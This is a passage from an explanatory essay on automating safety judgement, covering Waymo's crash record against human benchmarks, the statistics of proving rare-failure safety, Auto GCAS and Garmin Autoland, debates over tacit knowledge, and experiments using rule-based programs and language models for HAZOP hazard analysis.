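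Waymo then adjusts the human figures in two ways. It raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to busy districts, where people crash more, because its taxis spend much of their time there.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
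| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over the whole distance, that means about 180 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts over 1,000. The percentage reduction was greatest for single-vehicle crashes (2 injury crashes against a predicted 72) and almost as great for collisions between vehicles at intersections (15 against 404). It was smallest for rear-end collisions (88 against 169), probably because a car has limited ability to prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

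### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in these results, so they need an outside check. The best one is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports on crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage, and no other company publishes enough data to allow a comparison. IIHS president Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

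The two human benchmarks differ much more than the two results. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Theirs includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes or busy streets. Someone who distrusts Waymo's adjustments could compare Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 with the IIHS's overall human rate of 1.49. This comparison is biased against Waymo, whose count includes slight injuries that people often do not report, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. It is hard to doubt that Waymo has an advantage, though its size is uncertain.

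Another objection is that many driverless cars have nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's driverless sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using crashes from several driverless operators that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

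Jang's 42% estimate concerns the severity of crashes, so it cannot simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82%. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not a car is occupied. Airbag crashes are also down 82%, which is a good answer to most of the objection.

The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that comparing Waymo with how people do drive differs from comparing it with how well they could drive. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis has good reason to use the actual average. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful, sober friend would want a comparison with careful, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

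Finally, fewer crashes per mile may not make a city safer if total driving increases. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) notes that San Francisco had 26 traffic deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, and suggests that robotaxis may draw people away from public transport. City totals are a weak test, because Waymo drives such a small share of the miles. The concern about public transport is more serious, and Waymo answers it badly. It argues that crashes could rise overall only if it increased total driving by more than 80%. But if its injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, injury crashes will rise unless every 100 miles its cars drive replace at least 18 miles of human driving. A robotaxi trip that replaces a car trip easily meets that threshold, but one that replaces a train journey replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk to the roads however well the robotaxi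 drives.

### How many miles it takes to show that something is safe

The IIHS's overall estimate is that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, based on only 64 driverless crashes. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study compared 89 Waymo crashes with some 24 million human ones nationwide. This imbalance matters less than it seems, because precision depends mainly on the smaller group and on the size of the difference, which is large here.

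Deaths are much rarer, so their rate is harder to establish. Suppose fatal events occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a fatal event, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Consider a hypothetical fleet that had driven 270 million miles without a death. The 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate would be 3 divided by 270 million, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The national rate was 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The fleet's record would not yet be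 enough to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than the average American driver.

To show that its death rate was 80% below the 2025 figure, the fleet would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death. A fleet with exactly that death rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, saying it has driven too few miles.

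The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. The national rate counts people killed on all roads, including freeways. In the IIHS's data, which exclude freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that its rate was lower by driving about 140 million miles without a fatal crash.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles driven with all versions. Millions of safe miles with old versions could hide a dangerous fault in a new one for a while. Waymo therefore tests each new version by other means before releasing it, and does not offer the crash comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough.

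In aviation, it is impractical to prove a system safe enough just by counting failures. Hobbs and colleagues cite a standard for commercial aircraft that allows the most serious failures no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 137 years for 2,500 aircraft flying day and night. The 1,670 successful test recoveries of Auto GCAS show only that it fails less than about once in 560 attempts, and only in conditions like those of the tests. To support a stronger claim, engineers have to reason from how the system works.

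### What favours automatic action

Auto GCAS and automatic reactor shutdown share four features. Each guards against a narrow danger, such as hitting the ground. Instruments can measure whether that danger is close. Engineers know an action, such as pulling up or dropping the control rods, that almost always makes things safer when the trigger condition is met. They have also tested each system over the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work.

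People supplied all four. Mapes established which danger mattered, surveyors and programmers built the terrain database, and designers chose the manoeuvre and decided when the system must not intervene. The system acts better than a pilot in the moment partly because people made so many of the judgements before take-off. A hazard analysis usually starts without any of this, since its purpose is to find out what the dangers are.

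The system's companion for mid-air collisions addresses an equally narrow danger with an equally well-understood action. But other aircraft move, so their positions can't be stored in a database in advance, as terrain can. When AFRL described the companion system, ahead of flight tests planned for 2022, the software was ready, but the aircraft lacked a fast, encrypted data link for sharing their positions, which better software could not have replaced.

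Waymo is a different kind of exception, because driving is not a narrow danger with a single trigger. Its success suggests that the four features favour automatic action but are not all necessary. Automation has worked without a narrow danger here because crashes are common enough to count, Waymo limits where its cars may go, and a car that cannot handle a situation can usually stop or request remote assistance. The published comparison covers city streets, so it does not show how the cars behave on freeways or account for the times they have driven into closed lanes.

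### When nothing can be switched off

A reactor's chain reaction can be stopped and a car can usually pull over, but an aircraft can't be shut down in flight. Bainbridge used it as an example of a process that someone or something must therefore stabilise. Auto GCAS does this for only a few seconds. It steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot, who still has to land.

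Autoland, a system made by the aircraft electronics company Garmin, can start by itself or when anyone on board presses a button. It takes over the aircraft, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. Regulators first certified it in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). An aircraft has no simple safe state in the air, so the engineers had to automate the whole journey to a safe landing. This is far more complex than a five-second pull-up, because the best airport depends on weather, fuel, runways and other traffic.

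By October 2026, Autoland had been activated in one recorded real emergency. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure, and the system landed it near Denver. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if anything went wrong. They were conscious throughout but let the system finish because the situation was complex, according to Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* (2026).

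One successful landing is very weak statistical evidence that Autoland is reliable. A system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have one chance in 20 of succeeding on its only attempt. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come almost entirely from its design and testing, which depend on how well its engineers foresaw the emergencies in which someone would need it.

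## Tacit knowledge and whether software can acquire it

Autoland's engineers could prepare it only for emergencies that somebody had thought to describe. Experienced people know much about danger that they have never described, and critics of automation have long argued that software cannot have this knowledge. They were largely right about 1980s software. Their argument is much weaker against software that learns from examples, though part of it still holds.

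Such knowledge is usually called tacit knowledge, a term that comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", as Smith (2003) recounts in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*. Polanyi's example is that most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but cannot say how they do it. He adds that a witness can still convey much of this knowledge to the police by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. People who cannot find the words can therefore pass on some of what they know by picking out examples.

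### Why people leave knowledge unstated

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins (2010) points out that "tacit" can describe knowledge that nobody has stated or that nobody can state. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from stating it.

He calls knowledge relational when people could put it into words but haven't, for example because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that someone else needs it. Kletz's warning about plant drawings concerned this kind of knowledge. An operator who knows that the night shift leaves a hose connected could easily say so, but may never have had a reason to.

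Somatic knowledge is in the body and brain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, describe a driver who approaches a bend on a rainy day and feels through the seat that the car is going too fast. The driver could not say what speed would feel right, and working it out from the angle of the road would take too long.

Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it only by taking part in that community. To cross a busy junction safely, a cyclist has to make eye contact with drivers without provoking anyone, and the right way to do this differs between Amsterdam, Rome and Delhi. On a visit to China in 2005, Collins was in a car that crossed to the wrong side of an elevated highway and left by the on-ramp, while the vehicles coming up parted to let it through. The Chinese passengers did not find this unusual. The same manoeuvre in Britain could easily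 have killed someone, although the cars and the physics would have been the same.

Most skills combine all three. An experienced scaffold inspector might feel through a gloved hand that a joint is loose, know that this contractor tends to reuse worn fittings, and know roughly how much looseness the trade accepts. Collins similarly thinks that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that deciding how far a loaf may fall short of perfect requires knowing what people will accept.

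### Missing data and secret data

Data on the vent valve's actual position at Louisville were missing. No worker knew the position, even tacitly, so no interview could have revealed it, and the remedy was a position sensor.

A confidential test report is already written down, so software would need only permission to read it. Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, which makes sense for a sociologist who studies how knowledge spreads between people. For automation, it is more useful to separate written secrets, which require only access, from secrets held only in people's heads, which also require those people's cooperation. The company had its 2012 test results in its files, so they were neither tacit nor secret from it, but nobody used them.

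These distinctions considerably narrow the argument from tacit knowledge. A safety manager who says that software could never know what experienced workers know may be thinking mainly of things it could get from a sensor, a password-protected system or a good question.

### The case that software cannot have it

The argument itself is short:

1. Experts' safety judgement depends partly on knowledge that they cannot state.
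2. Software can use only what somebody has stated.
3. Software therefore lacks part of what experts use, and cannot replace them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart gave the idea of tacit knowledge influential support with a five-stage account of how people acquire skill. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour, that depend only on things anyone can measure. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sound is hard to put into words. A competent driver who takes an exit ramp too fast weighs the speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry they are in before choosing what to do. A proficient driver feels at once that the speed is wrong but must still decide how to respond. An expert slows down by the right amount without deliberating.

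Dreyfus and Dreyfus used this account to explain the disappointing record of expert systems, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and coding the rules they gave. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the method, complained that a specialist would agree with a proposed rule and then add that, after enough cases, it turned out not to be true. The brothers answer that the expert was not following rules at all. They argue that experts pressed for rules give the ones they learned as beginners and have since stopped using, and that a program built from those rules will be "at best competent". This explanation fits the rule-based HAZOP programs fairly well.

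The economist David Autor named this obstacle in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Computers had taken over much bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, but little of the work that needs flexibility, judgement and common sense. Autor argued that this was because programmers can automate a task only if they can write down its steps, and people understand the steps of many everyday tasks only tacitly. He did not think the obstacle was permanent, because engineers could simplify the surroundings until fixed rules were enough, or let a machine infer the rules from examples.

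### Learning without being told

Software that learns from examples can use knowledge that nobody has stated. A neural network begins by guessing at random. Each time it guesses, training adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to make better guesses more likely. After many repetitions it can recognise a face, although nobody has told it what makes the face recognisable.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati writes in *Polanyi's Revenge* (2021), an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, that babies recognise faces and handle objects long before they can reason. AI developed in nearly the reverse order, he argues, because programmers could write rules for reasoning but had none for seeing. Machines became good at seeing and hearing only when the internet supplied enough labelled pictures and recordings to learn from.

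Software can sometimes put experts' unstated knowledge into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. They used 700 real conversations, each ending with a primary-school pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o, an old OpenAI language model, read examples of these and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to be following. Cho and colleagues compared these steps with a three-step guide that other researchers had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors.

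The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them one of the guides or none, and asked each to reply to five pupils' mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. Novices who used guidance that GPT-4o had inferred from the experts' behaviour came closer to the experts' standard than novices who used the experts' own account.

The experiment has limits. GPT-4o also scored the replies on how useful, caring and human they seemed, and experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 as a check. Nobody measured whether pupils learned anything. Everything that mattered in these conversations was already text, which is rarely true in a chemical plant. Even so, the result weakens the premise about experts as well as the one about software. Polanyi's remark is about what people can say about their own knowledge, and an outside observer may be able to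 say more.

Collins had already conceded much of this. He argued that all somatic knowledge could in principle be made explicit, because it consists of causes and effects in the body that science could describe. Machines could balance a bicycle by 2010, and he saw nothing philosophically profound in that. Only collective tacit knowledge seemed to him out of reach.

### How much experts' intuition is worth

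According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, experts get their intuition from the outcomes of tens of thousands of situations. A driver could plausibly take that many bends in the road, but most engineers will never see a single runaway reaction. By this account, people should have good intuitions about dangers whose effects they see often and quickly, and poor ones about rare disasters.

Outcomes that are frequent enough to train a person are usually frequent enough to train a machine, provided that somebody records them, which helps the case for automation. For rare disasters, both lack examples and have to reason from chemistry, physics and other people's accidents. The case for automation is weaker where workers see outcomes every week but nobody writes them down.

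### What software loses by learning everything

Kambhampati's title refers to a drawback of the new methods. Once AI researchers had learned to handle tacit knowledge, they began to neglect explicit knowledge, even where people had clear rules and were willing to share them. He mentions a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple, and companies that turn their written operating procedures into data so that a program can learn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on learning them by watching colleagues.

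Software that learned only from what staff do would learn their dangerous behaviour too. From the staff at Louisville, it would have learned to stay and look for the fault instead of evacuating. Software can also learn the wrong associations. Kambhampati cites a commercially approved program for detecting skin cancer that was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks beside harmless moles.

Autor reaches a similar view in a 2024 essay, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class*, which describes AI as nearly the reverse of earlier computing because it is good at picking up tacit knowledge and unreliable with facts, numbers and rules. In *How to Use AI to Preserve and Expand EHS Knowledge*, Brandon (2026) gives an example from his work as safety director of a chemical company, where he asked an AI tool to summarise the standards for rupture discs because of a possible overpressure problem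 in a reactor. The answer looked professional but confused rupture discs with pressure relief valves. Brandon credits his experience with catching the mistake. But textbooks explain the difference between the two devices, so the tool had failed at explicit knowledge, and another program could have checked its answer.

Software that learns tacitly also shares the expert's difficulty in explaining a decision. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that a jury would ignore a ballistics expert who was certain which gun had fired a bullet but could say only that he had seen thousands. They think this would waste real expertise. A plant owner whose software calls for a shutdown on similar grounds must also decide whether to trust a judgement without a fuller explanation, but the owner can at least look up how often the software has been right.

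### What the philosophers said about driving

Driving has become the standard test of these arguments. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) writes that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars, and that Collins argued they would never drive through traffic to a destination. Waymo's taxis now make over half a million such trips a week, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If Lowney describes their claims accurately, both were wrong.

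*From Socrates to Expert Systems* uses driving to illustrate how people gain skill, but it criticizes only programs built from rules and facts, an approach the Dreyfus brothers expected researchers to abandon by the end of the twentieth century. A car that has learned from millions of miles of examples does not contradict that criticism, and might even confirm it.

Hubert Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. He reasoned that grandmasters grasp the whole board at once, whereas computers could only calculate moves. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains that computers needed to look only a little further ahead than anyone had expected. They won without acquiring the grandmaster's way of seeing. The conclusion of the argument from tacit knowledge therefore doesn't follow even if both its premises are true,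 because a machine that lacks an expert's knowledge may reach the same result another way. Auto GCAS, for example, works without a pilot's feel for a dive.

In his 2010 book, Collins says that negotiating traffic differs in kind from balancing a bicycle because it depends on unspoken conventions, and that nobody could imagine how to invent a machine that made such trade-offs with a human sensitivity to context. In a magazine article from the same year, quoted by the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), he calls the conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans". He is more cautious in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, where he answers reviewers. There he says only that collective knowledge resists explanation as far as anyone can foresee, and that some genius might change this tomorrow.

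Waymo's record counts against the claim that such a machine was unimaginable, but Collins had already offered a defence. Collins imagined a robot programmed to follow a table of every past instance of one pedestrian passing another. The table would soon be out of date because customs change, and if a person kept it current, that person would be supplying all the social understanding. Waymo has people in this role, since its engineers revise the software after incidents and the company decides where the cars may go.

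The comparison with a marionette is only partly fair, because a marionette moves when somebody pulls a string, whereas a Waymo car deals with thousands of drivers and pedestrians between software updates. People need updating too, since Collins says that someone kept apart from society gradually loses touch with its language and customs. Human drivers stay current by driving among other people every day, without anyone arranging it, while a driverless car stays current to the extent that its developers notice changes and respond. By 2024 Collins accepted that neural networks had narrowed this difference, since they can teach themselves new rules and could in principle keep up with a changing society.

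### Closed lanes, a traffic break and a hidden officer

Several failures in 2026 show where the cars still have trouble. Each could have come from missing social knowledge, poor perception or too few examples, and these explanations suggest different remedies.

In a construction zone incident in May, Waymo passenger Elliot Slade saw construction signs and flashing lights and felt the car speed up. Waymo paused freeway rides that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over such incidents. In the autumn, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways.

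Understanding a lane closure requires very little tacit knowledge, because road crews put up signs and lights so that strangers will understand it. Poor perception and too few examples are therefore better explanations for a driverless car's failure at a closure than a lack of tacit knowledge. Waymo began using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in November 2025, and its cars would have met few closures since then. At a closure, the road also no longer matches the map, and Google's driverless cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, relied so heavily on maps that people had prepared that Autor compared them in 2015 to trains on invisible tracks.

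But the autumn incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections for the spring ones, so a modest number of extra examples was evidently not enough. The software may have learned particular layouts of signs and barriers without learning what they have in common.

Philosophers have debated nearly the same distinction. Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if, roughly, a single internal structure produces all the behaviour that fits the rule, rather than a separate memorised response for each case. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this condition, but Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that today's language models can. A car with tacit knowledge of closures in this sense would be much more likely to recognise one with an unfamiliar layout.

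Waymo attributed the problem to unusual circumstances in its recall notice and was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars' records should help show whether the software failed to detect the signs, or detected them and drove on because it failed to work out what they meant.

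Missing social knowledge better explains an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco in early November, when a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break run by California Highway Patrol officers. In a traffic break, a patrol car puts on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Police use it to clear debris or protect the scene of a crash.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan remembers being confused by his first traffic break, in which an officer swerved across the road with lights flashing. He had no rule for the situation and had never seen an example of it, but he worked out that the officer did not want anyone to overtake, so he slowed down and stayed back. Now that the problem has come up, Waymo can easily add a rule against passing a weaving patrol car, as it could for almost any other single convention. It is much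 harder to write down the ability that let Hogan cope with a convention he did not know.

Machines may be able to acquire that ability. A language model that has read descriptions of police work might well guess why a patrol car is weaving, if the car could send it an accurate description of the scene quickly enough. The incident doesn't rule out Waymo's software learning to do this with further development, but many millions of miles of driving had not been enough by November 2026.

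The third failure happened at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo followed the officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer from it, and there was a collision. It seems more likely that the software failed to account properly for the officer still being there and in charge while out of sight than that it lacked social knowledge, because the car could evidently interpret the gestures. That is mostly a problem of perception and memory, although drivers also need some social sense of how long a wave still applies. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November. The fault is narrower than the one with closed lanes, which may be why the fix came sooner.

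Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, a mistake that can be avoided without tacit knowledge. The law specifies when drivers must stop, and the bus displays red lights and an extended arm. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars over this in December 2025. NHTSA is now investigating whether the remedy worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. If tacit knowledge were what driverless cars mainly lacked, school buses should have been among their easiest problems.

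### A boot on a radiator

The photo contest that Bodiagina describes directly but informally compared people's tacit knowledge with an AI model's. The trade magazine ISHN ran it on LinkedIn during 2025 and gave the model the same instruction for each photo, to find all the risks in it.

Bodiagina thinks context was the clearest difference between the readers and the model. In November, readers noticed part of a boot on a radiator and concluded that workers were drying their footwear there, which is a fire hazard. In March, they saw a funnel in a chemical container and inferred that people regularly poured from it rather than just storing it. In April, the model described a second worker as standing on the lower rungs of a ladder, but the readers could tell that the worker was holding it steady.

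The model did well in other months. In June it identified that workers could still turn a valve they had supposedly locked shut, because they had chosen the wrong kind of lock. It usually listed more items than the readers, partly because it often repeated the same risk several times in different words. Bodiagina also suggests that experienced people unconsciously filter out trivial problems, which would be useful tacit knowledge if they filter correctly. She acknowledges that they sometimes miss important problems.

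The boot example is better evidence of weak perception in one model in 2025 than of knowledge that software cannot acquire, although understanding the boot seems to require having worked in such places. In the same month as the boot example, the model made the more basic mistake of reporting no eye protection when a face shield was clearly visible. In February it described sealed paint cans as open, and in May it flagged cables fixed to a wall as a trip hazard. A model that misread images this badly may not have detected the boot at all. The habit of drying boots on radiators is also common enough for people to have written about it, as Bodiagina has now done.

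The contest has other weaknesses as a test. It covered only 11 scenes, which the magazine chose to illustrate common violations. It pitted many readers, who could each notice different things, against one model with one short instruction. If the model had been told to work out what people do in the room and what might go wrong, it might have given a different answer about the funnel. No one independently established which hazards were present. Planting hazards would solve that problem. A fairer trial would also compare individual inspectors with several current models.

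### Which limits have gone and which may last

Many of the limits that critics once attributed to computers in general turned out to be limits of written rules. Examples include recognising a face, choosing a chess move and steering through ordinary city traffic. Another is a test that Collins recommended in *Artifictional intelligence*, a BCS interview about his 2018 book of the same name. He asked Google's translation program to put into French a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too small. The program used the wrong gender for "it" because it did not link the word to the suitcase. Current language models handle such sentences routinely. When people say today that a safety task needs a human touch, the obstacle may also be a limit of written rules rather than of computers in general.

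Other limits concern knowledge that nobody has recorded. Cho and colleagues could extract the tutors' skill only because researchers had collected hundreds of conversations and asked experts to respond to each. Brandon has built an AI model of himself from over 300 pages of his presentations, notes and publications, so that younger colleagues can consult it after he has gone. The model can contain only what he wrote or what someone can infer from his writing. If the tutoring result carries over, a record of his decisions, including what he saw at the time and what happened afterwards, might preserve more of his judgement than his explanations do.

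Recording more would help with much of this, but operators who know that a microphone is running may stop telling each other which procedures they skip. Some important knowledge also exists mainly in conversation. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on talk within small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently access. Engineers who discuss over lunch which supplier's valves tend to stick are a similar group. They could tell a machine what they know, but somebody has to give them a reason to do so.

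The most lasting limit is probably that a community's practices keep changing, and new ones appear before anyone records them. Contractors bring in different habits, police improvise a way to close a road, and operators find a quicker way to clean a tank. A system could keep up if it had continual access to the people involved and could ask what they were doing. Collins thinks future models that understand speech and recognise objects well enough might even have something like a child's early upbringing. Such a system would overcome much of his objection, but only by depending on people for a steady supply of information.

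Learning a practice also does not show whether it is acceptable. If every crew on a site dries its boots on the radiators, a system that learns from them will classify this as normal, and a human inspector who has worked there for years may see it the same way. An inspector who objects anyway is trying to change the practice rather than describe it, and his success depends partly on whether the crews accept his authority to do so.

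## Experiments in automating hazard analysis

In a HAZOP, experienced people write down what they know about hazards, one line at a time. Researchers have been comparing programs' output with these worksheets since the 1990s.

### One line of a worksheet

Heino (1999), in *Fluid property reasoning in knowledge-based hazard identification*, reprints part of a real worksheet from February 1983. It concerns a plant that handles black liquor, a by-product of making paper pulp, which mills concentrate by evaporation and then burn. One line reads roughly like this:

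| Part | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe from evaporator to strong-liquor tank | High flow | The valve on the pump's wash-water line leaks, or someone has left it open | Water dilutes the strong liquor | Replace the fixed water pipe with a hose, attached only when needed |

To produce this line, a team chooses a part of the plant and combines a guide word, here "more", with a quantity such as flow to get a deviation from normal operation. The team then asks what could cause the deviation and what would follow. Here, liquor that is too dilute can cause an explosion in the furnace. The team also considers any existing safeguards, such as a meter that diverts dilute liquor away from the furnace. The 1983 form had no column for safeguards, but a present-day one would. If the safeguards seem inadequate, the team recommends a change.

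The recommended hose removes one route for the water but brings back the risk that someone leaves a hose connected, which the revised drawing would not show.

The team repeats these steps for each part, each guide word and each cause it can think of. The other guide words include "none", "less" and "reverse". The guide word "as well as" prompts the team to consider contaminants, and "other than" covers maintenance, start-up and shutdown.

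### HAZOPExpert

Vaidhyanathan, Venkatasubramanian and Dyke described one of the Purdue group's programs in *HAZOPExpert* (1996). They put the cost of a HAZOP at about $10,000 a week and estimated that American industry could spend $2 billion on such studies to meet a 1997 federal deadline.

HAZOPExpert kept general knowledge separate from facts about the plant. The general knowledge was in a library of 15 equipment models, including those for a pump, a tank and a stripper (a column in which steam drives dissolved gases out of a liquid). The stripper's model included a rule that dirt on the trays can raise the liquid level. The user supplied the plant's drawing and the properties of its materials. If those materials included solid impurities, the program added the possibility that solids might block the stripper's outlet. To analyse another plant, an engineer needed only a new drawing and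 new data on materials, if the library covered the equipment.

The developers tested HAZOPExpert on a plant that treats a refinery's waste water, which contains oil, ammonia and toxic hydrogen sulphide. A team had already carried out a HAZOP there, grouping the equipment into 12 sections to save time. The team considered 135 deviations and recorded 32 causes and 32 consequences, all of which HAZOPExpert found. The program could also examine every pipe and unit separately, a total of 734 deviations, in about an hour.

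The program was particularly good at following a disturbance through the plant. In one case, the boundary between oil and water in a drum fell too low. The team recorded that oil would leave with the water, while the program traced the oil through the later equipment to the stripper, which the oil would gum up.

HAZOPExpert also listed more causes and consequences than the team, mainly because it did not use quantities. Team members knew the design limits and normal operating conditions, so they could rule out consequences that would never occur, while the program assumed the worst case. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues did not report how many of the additional entries were real. Their test is good evidence that the program missed little of what the team had found, but it does not show that the full output was worth reading. The program also could not handle the guide words "reverse" and "other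 than", so it left out maintenance, start-up and shutdown.

### What kept such programs out of industry

A 1997 software catalogue listed HAZOP packages from seven companies, but none of the packages identified hazards automatically. Heino blamed this on the research programs' poor "correctness and completeness". The programs' general models described how equipment behaves but took little account of the chemicals inside it.

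As a remedy, Heino added facts about fluids to AutoHAZID, a program from Loughborough University. For a small system that pumps hexane, a solvent, these facts reduced the number of causes listed from 47 to 34 and the number of consequences from 26 to 20. For a simple separator, causes fell from 37 to 26 and consequences from 29 to 13. Heino checked the rejected entries and judged that dropping them was correct.

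One of the consequences the program rejected was a toxic release, because its data described hexane as non-toxic. That description is reasonable for a brief leak, where the main danger is fire, but workers who breathe hexane for months can suffer nerve damage. Whoever entered the data had decided, perhaps without noticing, that the analysis would leave out harm from long-term exposure.

In these tests, the facts about fluids could only remove entries from the list, so they made it more correct but not more complete.

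### Similar words and invalid scenarios

Language models do not need engineers to draw a graph for each kind of equipment, because they have learned a good deal of chemistry and engineering from text. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same plant diagram and instructions. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

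All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The similarity score was an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's output that matches the worksheet and recall (R) is the share of the worksheet that the model's output matches. F1 is high only when both are high.

A model's sentence can closely match the experts' sentence and still be wrong. Suppose the experts wrote "control valve fails closed, causing high pressure in the tank upstream", and a model wrote "control valve fails open, causing high pressure in the tank upstream". Ten of the 11 words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 91%. But a valve that fails open lets the tank empty, so the pressure would fall. Measures that compare the meanings of words rather than their spelling have a similar weakness, because "open" and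 "closed" occur in similar contexts. Worksheets also repeat the same equipment names and stock phrases on every page, which raises the similarity between any two worksheets.

Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. At the proportions above, about 6 to 13 of those would be valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, such as telling operators to check a valve, although procedures fail when people forget them.

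The share of valid scenarios is close to the 10 to 30% that HAZID's developers reported for their rule-based tool, though the two studies may have judged scenarios differently. The language models reached that share without hand-written rules, and the cheapest cost about one cent per worksheet. These models are old by December 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

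### Rating hazards in cars

After finding a hazard, analysts have to rate it. Carmakers use the standard ISO 26262, which Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, explain in detail. It has three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (a situation that practically never arises) to E4 (one that arises on almost every drive).
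- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with higher numbers for situations in which the driver or others are less able to avoid harm.

The standard combines the three ratings in a table, but adding the numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means class D, which requires the most rigorous development. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, means QM (quality management), for which the standard requires only ordinary quality control.

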